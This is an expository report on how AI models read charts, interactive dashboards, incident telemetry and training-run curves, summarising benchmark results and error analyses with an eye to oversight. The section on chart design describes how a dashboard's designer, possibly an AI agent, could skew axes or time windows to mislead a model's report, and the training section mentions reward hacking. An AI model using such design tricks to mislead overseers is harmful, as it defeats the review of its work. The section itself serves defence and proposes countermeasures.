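The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable label in 23% of its general descriptions but only 8% of its answers to direct questions. A question can contain a false assumption, such as a limit line that isn't on the chart. On a scale where 1 means the model always rejects such questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.77. An engineer who asks how far the load is above the limit may therefore get a number even if the panel shows no limit.

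### Influence through chart design

Whoever draws a chart can influence a model's report without changing the data. Suppose a client judges a contractor's service using a dashboard the contractor supplies. The contractor could start the time window just after an outage, or stretch an axis until a steady rise in errors looks flat. An auditor who compared the plotted values with the database would find no discrepancy. The designer could also be an AI system, since some agents, including those in the IBM software mentioned earlier, already draw dashboards.

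Different chart designs mislead people and models, so a quick look by a person is not a dependable safeguard. Tonglet and colleagues report that models answered 7% of questions correctly when a chart showed values as areas, while people in an earlier study answered 92% correctly. With dual axes, the models scored 36% and people 16%. These figures come from a few charts and older models, but they suggest that a chart can look harmless to the overseer and still mislead the model.

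The text around a chart can also mislead a model. Oamen and colleagues inserted two or three false claims into otherwise accurate captions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the figure rather than the caption for 89% of the claims, but Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, did so for only 5%.

All these experiments used well-known distortions. Someone who could try many chart designs on the same model and keep the one that produced the most favourable report would probably have a stronger effect.

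An overseer can reduce the risk by requiring a fixed template that sets the axis ranges, directions and labels, and that the party under review cannot edit. Redrawing a chart from the source data has a similar effect and avoids the extraction errors that limited the remedies above. The overseer should also choose the time window, because a chart with accurate axes can still leave out the day of an outage.

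## Answering questions from interactive dashboards

Unlike a single chart, an interactive dashboard shows much of its data only after someone operates the controls. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether checkout errors rose more in Europe than in Asia last week. An agent has to find the error-rate panel among a dozen others, set one menu to "checkout" and another to "Europe", and choose the dates. It then has to read two values, switch to Asia, read two more and compare the increases.

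An agent answering questions from a dashboard has to keep track of the dashboard's state (the current combination of tabs, filters and selections) and remember which state each number came from. If the region menu is still set to Asia when the agent needs a value for another region, it will be reading the wrong data, even if it reads the chart accurately. On many dashboards, clicking a bar in one chart also filters the others, so the data can change in a panel the agent isn't looking at.

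Combining values can magnify reading errors. If a response time rose from 230 to 250 milliseconds and the agent reads each value to within 5%, it could report anything from a rise of 44 milliseconds to a fall of 4.

But interaction can also make reading easier. When the mouse pointer rests on a mark, many dashboards display a tooltip, a small box with the exact value. An agent that can place the pointer accurately can then read the value instead of estimating it from the mark's position.

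### The DashboardQA test

Kartha, Masry and colleagues (2025), in *DashboardQA*, tested agents on 112 dashboards from Tableau Public, a website where people share dashboards on subjects such as health and the economy. Eight annotators, partly with the help of models, wrote 405 questions, which form 292 tasks in five categories:

- Factoid (74 tasks): a fact or short calculation, such as the year between 2008 and 2014 in which China consumed the least cotton.
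- Multiple choice (80): four or five options, often close together.
- Hypothetical (65): a forecast or a "what if" question.
- Multi-dashboard (46): a question that needs values from two dashboards.
- Conversational (27): three to seven linked questions, of which the agent had to answer only the last.

Each agent worked on a virtual computer with the dashboard open in a browser at 1920 × 1080 pixels. At each step, up to a maximum of 25, the agent received a screenshot, wrote down its reasoning and issued a mouse or keyboard command. In some runs it also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen with their names, positions and sizes.

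The researchers accepted numerical estimates within 0.5% of the reference answer when they reviewed the questions, but allowed a 5% margin when they scored the agents.

| Agent | Screenshot only | Screenshot and accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86% | 38.69% |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 33.09% | not tested |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 22.69% | 18.50% |
| GPT-4o | 11.50% | 22.94% |
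| GPT-5 mini | 1.03% | 15.28% |

Gemini had the highest score, 38.69%. OpenAI's computer-use agent had its best score, 22.69%, in a different condition. With only a screenshot, OpenAI's agent did almost twice as well as Gemini.

The table also suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the controls. Adding Jedi-7B, a small open model that works out where on the screen to click, nearly tripled GPT-4o's score. Gemini's score more than tripled when it received the positions of the controls as text. Even then, it scored only 15% on questions about two dashboards and 46% on multiple choice, where guessing would have scored 20–25%.

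People also found the questions hard. In a sample of 367 questions, two annotators agreed on the answer only 74.93% of the time before revision. If they agreed only when both were right, and their errors were independent, each was right about 87% of the time (the square root of 0.75). The estimate is rough because some disagreements probably came from unclear wording and others from the strict 0.5% margin. The annotators then revised the disputed questions and dropped those they couldn't settle, so an agent could score above this figure. Still, it suggests that a person answering such questions without a second check would get some wrong.

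### One question, step by step

One task asked by what percentage the availability of whole milk fell between 1990 and 2010, and by what percentage that of shortening, a cooking fat, rose. Kartha (2026), in *Towards Agentic Vision-Language Models for Question Answering on Interactive Dashboards*, shows part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's log:

1. Gemini made a sound plan, which ended with calculating the two percentages and comparing them with the answer options.
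2. At step 4, it rested the pointer on the whole-milk line and read 97.9 from the tooltip. It noticed that this was the value for 1989 and decided to move the pointer slightly to the right.
3. At step 5, it recorded 97.9 as the value for 1990 and went on to look for 2010.

Gemini read the number correctly and identified the year as wrong, but then lost track of which year the number belonged to and used it in the calculation. An overseer who saw only the final percentages would have no sign of the error.

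In another task, GPT-4o had to find the age at which employed people first clearly outnumber those outside the labour force, then look up a population figure for that age in a second view. It assumed the age was 25 without reading it from the chart and answered 400,000 when the correct answer was 300,000.

Agents did get some long calculations right. One question asked for the ratio of mortgage complaints nationwide to mortgage denials in New York. Gemini found 643,505 applications and a denial rate of 16.6% printed on one dashboard. Together, these give about 106,822 denials. It found 12,470 complaints printed on the other dashboard and correctly answered 0.117.

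### Where the agents got stuck

The version of the study that Kartha, Masry and colleagues (2026) published in March counts the tasks in which each of the two best agents ran into a given kind of trouble:

| Kind of trouble | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o with Jedi-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Operating menus, tabs and other controls | 66 | 29 |
| Getting information out of a chart | 43 | 10 |
| Planning | 25 | 19 |

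Controls caused half of each agent's problems, and drop-down menus accounted for 40 of Gemini's 66 problems with controls. Kartha explains that GPT-4o went through the logs and recorded every problem, including those an agent overcame, for example by typing an option it had failed to click. The counts therefore don't measure wrong answers, which may be why Gemini had more than twice as many problems as the other agent and still scored higher.

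The counts also leave out most misreadings. The chart category covers failures of interaction, such as resting the pointer beside a data point. If an agent followed the wrong line without difficulty, the error would not be counted as an obstacle. The researchers give only examples of such errors. In one, Gemini had to project which country would import the most cotton and chose Bangladesh because it misread China's steeper rise as a fall.

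Agents also revisited the same views without making progress. Asked whether houses had more beds on average than three other categories, GPT-4o with Jedi-7B had seen all four values by step 9 but kept returning to the same views until it ran out of steps. Gemini reached the 25-step limit in 77 tasks. More steps would probably not have helped, because doubling the limit on 50 randomly chosen tasks left its accuracy unchanged at 35%.

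### Later agents

Agents have improved since then. *DashAct* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar test with 348 questions on 142 dashboards. The agents received only screenshots and had at most 20 turns. Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered 51.7% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47.7%, while no agent in DashboardQA had exceeded 33% from screenshots alone. The two tests use different questions, so the size of the gain is only approximate. DashAct's dashboards were more crowded, but its questions needed fewer key actions, 2.2 on average compared with 4.0 for the DashboardQA questions that the researchers adapted to the same format.

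The researchers also tested parts of the task separately. In one test, they put the dashboard in the correct state, gave the model the history so far and asked it for the next action. In another, they described a target and asked the model to point to it.

| Model | Final answer correct | Next action correct | Pointing at controls | Pointing at chart marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.7% | 47.9% | 90.3% | 64.7% |
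| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.7% | 49.8% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| OpAgent-32B | 33.0% | 34.0% | 88.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 2.3% |

Except for GPT-5, which could hardly point at anything, these models almost always found the control they were told to find. They had much more trouble with bars, points and other marks, and an agent has to put the cursor on a mark to see its tooltip.

Deciding what to do was even harder. Of the steps that Gemini 3 Flash missed when it worked alone, it got 27% right when given the correct state and history. It located the target in another 38% when told what to look for, and in another 17% when the researchers also highlighted or isolated the right panel. It failed on the remaining 18% in every condition. These were single attempts, though, and in live runs Gemini sometimes missed a mark, saw from the tooltip where the pointer had landed, and corrected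 itself.

Cropping makes a chart easier to read but can make it harder to operate. Claude Sonnet 5's pointing accuracy fell from 75% to 62% when the model saw only the relevant panel, but rose to 80% when the researchers instead greyed out the rest of the screen.

Agents do better when they don't have to point at things on the screen. *WidgetVA* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models named commands such as "filter" and "zoom", and queries that return values as text. On tasks with several linked charts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61 out of 100 and people scored 57. On tasks with one chart, Luna scored 73 and people scored 75. Only two people took part, and they did only a tenth of the tasks, so this is weak evidence that the model matches people in general. Luna also scored 47 on the linked charts without operating them, so a good part of its score there didn't depend on interaction.

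Models sometimes took the correct steps but still gave a wrong answer. This happened in 4% of Luna's attempts and 14% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's. In one case, Luna filtered, sorted and compared the bars correctly, then answered "West" instead of "East".

An agent also needs to know which control changes which chart. *Dashboard2Code* (Niu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models explore 180 dashboards and write code to rebuild them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79 out of 100 overall but 64 on the dashboards with the most complex links between controls and charts. An agent that misunderstands one of these links may believe it has filtered a chart that still shows all the data.

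None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or a Gemini 4 model, which would probably score higher.

### Locating the part that answers a question

An overseer could check an agent's answer more easily if the agent marked the bar or point it came from. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *Show Me the Answer* with 777 dashboard images and 2,167 requests, such as finding the highest bar in the chart on the left. The model had to draw a box around the target. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together.

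| Model | Right chart on the dashboard | Right element in a cropped chart | Right element on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 44% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 23% | 4% |
| VGD-Net | 92% | 68% | 67% |

Gemini usually found the right chart but seldom the exact element. In separate tests, it found the chart 82% of the time and the element within a chart 44% of the time. At those rates, it would do both about 36% of the time (0.82 × 0.44), but it succeeded only 20% of the time when it had to do both at once.

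VGD-Net, the researchers' own system, divides the request into a part about the chart and a part about the element. It then finds the chart, crops the image to it and searches the crop for the element. Without the chart-finding stage, its success rate fell from 67% to 26%. The researchers had trained VGD-Net on similar dashboards, which gave it an advantage in the comparison with general models.

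The scoring is also strict for thin bars and small points, where a box that is off by a few pixels can fail even though a person could often still tell which mark the model meant. A box around the wrong chart would be a more useful warning, because it would reveal an error that people couldn't see from the number alone.

### How errors compound

An answer built from several readings is right only if the agent gets enough of them right. If each of n readings is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability that all are right is

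pⁿ

The best model in PlotGround has p = 0.875, which gives it a 67% chance of getting three readings all right, 51% for five, and the 26% mentioned earlier for ten. To get all ten right 90% of the time, a model would need to read each value correctly about 99% of the time.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, and DashboardQA provides a rough check. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51% on tasks that took a person one or two steps. If every step were equally likely to go wrong and errors were independent, a six-step task would be like three two-step tasks in a row, and Gemini would succeed at most 13% of the time (0.51³). It scored 29% on tasks with six or more steps. Multiple-choice guesses and partial credit for text answers explain some of the difference, but agents also notice and correct some of their mistakes.

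Errors also cluster because some dashboards are harder than others. Suppose a model reads 99% of values correctly on half of its dashboards and 76% on the other half. Its average is still 87.5%, but it reads ten out of ten values correctly on 90% of the easy dashboards and 6% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. The overseer may not know which kind of dashboard the report came from.

A shared cause can make errors even more likely to occur together. If an agent sets a dashboard to the wrong region and then reads ten values, all ten are wrong. In the extreme case, where each report's readings are either all correct or all wrong, an average accuracy of 87.5% means that 87.5% of reports are entirely correct. The wrong reports may still look consistent, because all their numbers come from the same wrong data.

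An overseer learns more from a spot check when errors cluster. If errors are independent, confirming one of the ten readings raises the chance that all ten are right only from 26% to 30%. But if the main risk is a wrong filter, confirming one value against the source data also checks the filter for every other value read in the same dashboard state. An agent should therefore report the panel, filters and time range with each number, so that the overseer can check one value from each state.

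## Interpreting telemetry from real software incidents

Engineers dealing with an outage look at charts of telemetry, the measurements that servers and programs send out as they run. They want to know whether a pattern is abnormal, when it began, and whether it is related to a strange pattern in another panel, but they seldom need an exact value. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, April 2026) tests models on 750 questions of this kind, using data from real incidents at Datadog, a monitoring software company that employs most of the researchers.

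### From incidents to questions

Datadog's engineers discuss an incident in a chat thread and paste in charts as they investigate. The researchers collected 142 of the time series behind these charts from 63 incidents in March 2025, with 5.38 million data points in all. A series can contain many lines, such as one for each data centre. Half of the series have more than ten lines, and the largest has 2,283.

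A vision-language model with access to the whole discussion suggested answers, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. The answer key therefore draws on what the engineers learned during the incident as well as on the chart. The models under test received the plot, the question and a caption describing what the series measured, but not the discussion.

In this test, an anomaly is a stretch of data that an expert engineer would investigate. Whether something is an anomaly depends on what the line represents. A small spike in unauthorised access attempts may be more serious than a brief spike in response time, and one server restarting may be routine even though twenty restarting together would not be.

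The questions form three tiers:

- Tier I (111 questions): is there an anomaly? In an invented example from the researchers' instructions, the number of unavailable copies of a service climbs from 0 to about 30, so the answer is yes.
- Tier II (306 questions): which lines does the anomaly affect, when does it start and end, how large is it, and what type is it? In the same example it starts at 11:11:40, and the best answer for its size is 25, from options between 0.1 and 625.
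- Tier III (333 questions): are the anomalies in two series related, and which comes first? In one real case, the first series showed how full a queue was and the second how many copies of a service were available. The correct answer was that the anomaly in the queue came first.

Tier I questions have two options and the others have five, one of which is always that there is no anomaly.

Xie and colleagues also built a hybrid model that joins Qwen3-VL 32B to Toto, a Datadog model that forecasts monitoring data. The hybrid receives the numbers as well as the plot. They trained it on 12,000 synthetic questions and 395 based on real incidents from the following month.

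### Why always answering "yes" scores 84.7%

Because the charts came from incidents, 94 of the 111 series in Tier I contain an anomaly. A program that always answers "yes" is therefore right in 84.7% of cases.

For this reason the researchers also report macro-F1, which builds on the F1 score used earlier for misleading charts. If a model gives an answer correctly TP times, gives it wrongly FP times and misses it FN times, its score for that answer is

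F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 188/205, or 0.917, for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average is 0.459, which the researchers write as 45.9%.

Only one combination of hits and misses fits each model's accuracy and macro-F1 on Tier I, so the two scores are enough to work out what kind of mistake it made:

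| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Anomalies missed (of 94) | False alarms (of 17 normal series) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 84.7% | 45.9% | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.3% | 65.8% | 0 | 13 |
| Datadog's hybrid | 84.7% | 66.3% | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 67.8% | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 82.0% | 66.9% | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.1% | 62.6% | 10 | 11 |

Of these models, only Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than the program that always answers "yes". It caught every anomaly but raised an alarm on 13 of the 17 normal series. No model recognised even half of the normal series. At that rate, most alarms in everyday monitoring would be false, as with misleading charts. The false alarm rate in practice would probably be lower, because engineers had posted these series during an incident, so they are likely to look more suspicious than an average panel. The sample of 17 is also small.

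### Models and people on the same questions

| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Tier I accuracy | Tier II accuracy | Tier III accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 72.7% | 64.6% | 89.3% | 67.7% | 71.4% |
| Non-domain experts | 69.7% | 60.7% | 80.4% | 63.2% | 72.0% |
| Datadog's hybrid | 63.9% | 48.9% | 84.7% | 55.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 51.9% | 82.0% | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 51.4% | 81.1% | 54.2% | 61.3% |
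| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.1% | 49.6% | 82.9% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.8% | 46.7% | 88.3% | 52.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 52.8% | 45.1% | 80.2% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| Most common answer | 45.1% | 17.3% | 84.7% | 30.1% | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 24.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The models' overall accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the order of the top three means nothing.

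The human scores are less certain. The expert and non-expert groups each had two people, all four time series researchers at Datadog, and they answered a random quarter of the questions (188). With that many questions, one person's score has a margin of error of more than six points, so the three-point gap between experts and non-experts may well be due to chance.

The table also makes the gap between people and models look larger than it was, because the models answered all 750 questions and the people answered only 188. On those 188, GPT-5 got 58 wrong, for an accuracy of 69%. That is level with the non-experts and less than four points below the experts.

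These results don't show that GPT-5 could replace an engineer on call. Xie and colleagues suspect that some of the experts' mistakes came from tedium and from an interface that didn't let them interact with the charts. During a real incident, an engineer can zoom in, hide lines and ask a colleague what a measurement means.

Accuracy varied widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 did worst when asked which of three named lines were abnormal. It got 12 of 38 right (32%), fewer than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The experts got 78%, though on only nine questions each. This task requires matching a line to its name, the binding step that also caused errors on contour plots, and these charts may have hundreds of lines.

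On questions about the size of an anomaly, GPT-5 scored 66% and the experts scored 61%. The answer options often differ by a factor of five or ten, so misreading a value by even 20% would rarely change the answer. A model that chose the wrong size had more likely misjudged what the normal level would have been or overlooked the peak.

The clearest improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was on start times, where the score rose from 45% to 64%. The experts scored 68% and Datadog's hybrid only 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's weakest task was identifying the order of two anomalies. It scored 25%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 48.5%.

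### What the models got wrong

Xie and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, then sorted 50 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 48% to perception errors, such as overlooking a rising line or inventing a value. In another 42%, the model did not use the caption or some of the lines, or lacked knowledge of how such systems work. The remaining 10% were failures to follow instructions. For example, a model would find no anomaly in one of the two series but still choose the option that the two anomalies were uncorrelated.

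The 50 cases came from all the models, including weak ones, so the shares may be quite different for GPT-5. The difference between 48% and 42% could also be due to chance, since there are so few cases. It is safer to conclude that both causes are common, and that better visual perception alone would leave many of the errors uncorrected.

In one case, GPT-5 overlooked gaps in a line, a worrying mistake for anyone who monitors a system for failures. The line showed how many parts of a message queue a program was handling, and a second series showed network requests to the queue. The first line was flat at 1.0 but had gaps where the system had failed, and requests dropped at the same times. GPT-5 read the line's value correctly but reported no anomaly because the line never left 1.0.

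Gemini 3 Pro's answer about the queue and the copies of a service has a different problem. It reads the chart accurately but explains the incident differently from the answer key. Gemini reported that both series began to rise at around 07:00, that the number of copies started falling at 09:30, and that the queue was full by about noon. It concluded that the loss of copies had filled the queue. According to the answer key, the growing load came first, triggered the launch of more copies and then made them crash. Gemini's explanation is plausible if the anomaly is the moment the queue filled up, and the chart alone doesn't contain enough information to determine which explanation is right.

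In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic to report the same weakness outside the test. Palcuie writes that models are superhuman at going through logs but still confuse correlation with causation when they look for the root cause of an incident.

The experts made other kinds of mistakes, sometimes being careless about exact times or misunderstanding the question. One expert judged two bursts of errors to be correlated when they had occurred five days apart. GPT-5 and the hybrid both got that question right, although the hybrid's explanation contained invented details.

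A right answer can therefore come with a wrong explanation. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that specialised models for answering questions about time series often gave explanations describing features the data did not contain, even when those explanations agreed with the final answer. An engineer who checks only whether the explanation supports the answer would miss these errors.

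### Without the plot, without the caption

To find out what the models were relying on, Xie and colleagues took away the plot or the caption:

| Input | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 macro-F1 | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 32.9% | 22.3% | 35.2% | 20.0% |
| Plot only | 56.3% | 46.5% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Plot and caption | 62.7% | 51.9% | 47.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 clearly needed the plot, since its accuracy fell by 30 points without it. On Tier I, however, its accuracy was about the same without the plot (82.9%) as with it (82.0%). The plot's effect on those questions shows up instead in macro-F1, which rose from 53.9% to 66.9% with the plot.

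Chen, Ni and colleagues ran a similar check on four specialised systems. With the data removed, three of the systems labelled every series normal and the fourth labelled every series abnormal. Each was still right around 50% of the time, because about half the series in the test set were normal. The accuracy of one system, ChatTS, at detecting anomalies rose from 62% to 69% when the researchers shuffled the values into random order. An overseer can run a similar test by asking a model the same question with a blank panel in place of the chart. If the answer doesn't change, the original answer may not have come from the chart.

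Captions raised GPT-5's score by about six points and made no clear difference to GPT-4o's. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) tested the effect of context in a more controlled setting. It simulated simple mechanical systems, such as a bouncing ball, and changed one property partway through, such as the strength of gravity. Agents were much better at working out what had changed when they had a description of the system. For engineers using a capable model, it is probably worth adding a sentence that explains what a panel measures.

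### Plots against numbers

GPT-5 scored higher when given the data as a plot (62.7%) than as text (56.4%). Most of the difference was in Tier II, where it scored 56% from plots and 45% from text. *KairosVL* (2026) reports the same pattern in two older models. In three real-world scenarios, GPT-4o scored 65% to 83% from images and 18% to 42% from text. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored higher from images in all three, by 7 to 31 points.

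Earlier experiments found models far more accurate with printed values than with positions on an axis, but those charts had only a handful of values. An average series in ARFBench has about 38,000. At the five to eight tokens per value that *KairosVL* measured for GPT-4o, writing them all out would take 190,000 to 300,000 tokens, while a high-resolution image took about 1,400.

Xie and colleagues therefore had to thin out the longer series before giving them to the models as text, and where that wasn't enough, they cut out part of the middle. If the anomaly was in the missing part, the model couldn't find it. So the comparison shows that a plot is the better way to fit a very long series into one prompt, but not that models understand plots better than numbers in general.

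Plots lose information too. The images in the test were at most 1,500 pixels on each side, so the series with 2,283 lines had more lines than its image had rows of pixels. The longest lines had almost 41,000 points, at least 27 for each column of pixels. Abou-Amal, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in *Introducing ARFBench* that they often couldn't draw a series without repeating colours or hiding some lines behind others. This may be why GPT-5 was better at picking out abnormal lines from text (47% correct) than from plots (32%). When a panel has dozens of lines, an engineer could plot only the few that matter before asking a model about them.

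### Datadog's interest and the newer models

Datadog has a commercial stake in these results. It sells software for investigating incidents, and InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes the company's expansion into tools for monitoring AI agents. Datadog supplied the data, most of the researchers and the model with the highest accuracy. That model had an advantage over the other models because it was trained on questions from the same company, made with the same method.

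However, not all the published results favor Datadog. An earlier abstract of *ARFBench*, on the ICLR conference website, listed the hybrid with the highest macro-F1 of all the models, but in the April paper it ranked fourth, behind GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Datadog has also released the questions, so others can repeat the test.

The hybrid provides some evidence that reading the numbers and the plot together helps. Qwen3-VL 32B scored 52.8% before extra training and 56.9% after training on the researchers' questions. It reached 63.9% with Toto attached.

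As of 25 April 2026, the newest models on Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it has no results for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Those models would probably score higher, although GPT-5.4 did no better overall than GPT-5.

Newer models have taken other incident tests, which mostly involve agents and raw telemetry rather than pictures of charts. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* with 47%. In that test, agents read logs and traced the connections between services to find the cause of a failure. Grafana Labs' *Evaluate AI models for observability* describes another test, updated in October, in which agents complete 64 tasks in a working monitoring system. Each agent attempts every task three times, because a model that finds the cause once may follow a false lead the next time. ARFBench does not use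 a working system or repeated attempts. Its models answer a single question from fixed material and cannot ask for another chart.

### Combining a model with an expert

The highest accuracy in the ARFBench paper is 87.2%, which Xie and colleagues call a "superhuman frontier". They calculated it for a hypothetical team of one expert and one model, counting each of the 188 questions as correct if either answered it correctly. This assumes a perfect judge who always picks the right answer when one of the two has it.

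The paper names GPT-5 as the model in one place and the hybrid in another. GPT-5 got 58 of the questions wrong and the hybrid got 59 wrong, so it hardly matters which name is correct.

GPT-5 and the experts failed on partly different questions. Both experts were wrong on 23 questions, and GPT-5 got 11 of these right. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 got wrong.

A second expert would have helped just as much, though. The two experts were both wrong on only 23 of the 188 questions, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers would have been right on the other 165 (87.8%). The model's advantage is that it is available at any hour and answers in seconds.

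How much a real team would gain depends on the judge. With the experts' average accuracy of 72.7% and GPT-5's 69.1%, the 87.2% breaks down roughly as follows:

| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Expert and model both right | 55% |
| Only the expert right | 18% |
| Only the model right | 15% |
| Both wrong | 13% |

On about a third of the questions, either the expert or the model is right, but not both, and the judge has to choose between them. Choosing at random would give the team 71% accuracy, slightly worse than the expert alone. To improve on the expert, the judge has to pick the right answer in more than 56% of these cases, and picking it in 80% of them would raise the team's accuracy to about 81%. In practice the judge is usually the same expert, so the gain depends on whether the expert can tell when the model is wrong.

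Agreement between the expert and the model is useful even without a good judge. In the worst case, where they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, they would still be right on about 81% of the questions on which they agree. An engineer who writes down an answer before looking at the model's can therefore check more closely only when the two differ.

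## Watching AI training runs

Training a large AI model can take weeks, and researchers follow it mainly through a few curves. The main one is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. If a language model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is

−ln p

in units called nats. At an average loss of 3 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%. The loss tends to fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so researchers often plot it on log axes, which models have trouble reading.

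In reinforcement learning, researchers also watch the reward, the average score the model's answers receive. The reward should rise, but it jumps around from step to step, and a rising reward can mean that the model has found a way to score well without doing the task. Researchers also look for spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. Some disappear within a few steps, but others are the start of a collapse.

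Small differences on loss curves matter. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 72 versions of a small language model and found that one change to the code raised the final loss by 0.116 nats. At a loss of 3.3 nats, a reading could be off by more than that, up to 0.165 nats, and still pass the common 5% tolerance. On a log axis from 3 to 12 nats over 400 pixels, the effect of the code change would be about 10 pixels high.

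A wrong reading can lead a researcher to stop the wrong run. Researchers often start a sweep, a group of runs that differ in a few settings, and stop the unpromising ones early. If they watch n runs for the first 20% of the planned training and then finish m of them, they spend

0.2 + 0.8m/n

of what it would cost to finish them all. With ten runs and one finisher, that is 28%. But if they stop the run that would have been the best, they may never find out, because nobody sees how it would have ended. The opposite mistake, continuing a run that is going to fail, wastes computing time but eventually becomes obvious.

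### Predicting the rest of a run

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, Tea Leaves, to test whether AI models can make this judgement. It contains 682 real training runs with public logs. Pretraining (the first, longest stage of training), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning account for 150 runs each, mostly from large, well-documented projects. The other 232 are "community runs" by 184 authors who shared their models on the Hugging Face Hub. Each AI model tested is given the first 20% of a run and predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30% of the planned training to the end.

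The models received numbers and text but no images. For pretraining and fine-tuning, the prompt contained ten averages, each covering 2% of the planned run. For reinforcement learning, the prompt contained the logged values themselves. The models also received the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the code.

This makes the study a useful control for chart reading. The models' difficulties can't have come from misplacing a mark, misreading an axis or confusing two lines. But Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the test with charts, so their results don't show how much worse the same models would do with them.

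To score a forecast, the researchers divided its average error by the error of a very simple forecast, which assumes that the curve stays at its last observed value. Call this ratio ρ. The skill score for a group of n runs is

S = 1 − (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ)^(1/n)

If the simple forecast is off by 0.3 nats and a model's forecast by 0.1, ρ is one third and the skill is 0.67. A skill of 0 means the model did no better than repeating the last value.

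| Type of run | Runs | Strongest language models | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 150 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 150 | 0.35 to 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Community | 232 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.07 |

A curve fitter extends a curve from its shape alone, without information about the experiment. On smooth loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning combined, the best curve fitter, LC-PFN, scored 0.62, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.66. The language models had a clearer advantage when they had less of the run to work from. On a smaller set of questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.51 to 0.54 from the first tenth of a run, while LC-PFN scored 0.18.

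Rewards were much harder to predict because they are noisy. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on rewards, so its forecasts were worse than repeating the last value. An overseer can't assume a model that predicts losses well will also predict rewards well.

The description and code raised Claude Opus 5's score on rewards from 0.33 to 0.43. They were especially useful when the start of a curve was misleading. Many runs begin with a warmup, during which the training software gradually increases the size of each learning step. A curve that is flat during warmup may still fall a long way, and someone who sees only the curve could mistake the run for a failure. On runs whose observed part was mostly warmup, the description and code cut Claude's error by about a third.

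All methods lost most of their skill on the community runs, whose logs had about 7 measurements in each 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the curated logs. Thinning the curated logs to the same density, with comparable noise, reproduced 95% of the gap in the lowest achievable error, as measured by fitting the best possible smooth curve in hindsight. A better model could do little about this, whether it read charts or numbers, because the missing measurements were never in the log, so recording values more often would help more.

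### Runs that fail

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise runs that were about to fail, using 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones. When failure was 2% of the planned training away (about 14 hours in a 30-day run), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. When failure was 10% away (about three days), the language models did so between 61% and 67% of the time.

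That isn't accurate enough for an alarm. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method, a standard statistical model that used features of the curve, caught 41% of the failures. Language models given the settings, description and code caught 36%. One simple threshold did better, but only because it used the same measurement that the researchers had used to label 38 of the 100 failures.

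If 20 out of 100 runs were going to fail, the best method would catch about 8 of them and raise false alarms on 16 of the 80 healthy runs. A researcher who stopped every run with an alarm would stop twice as many healthy runs as failing ones.

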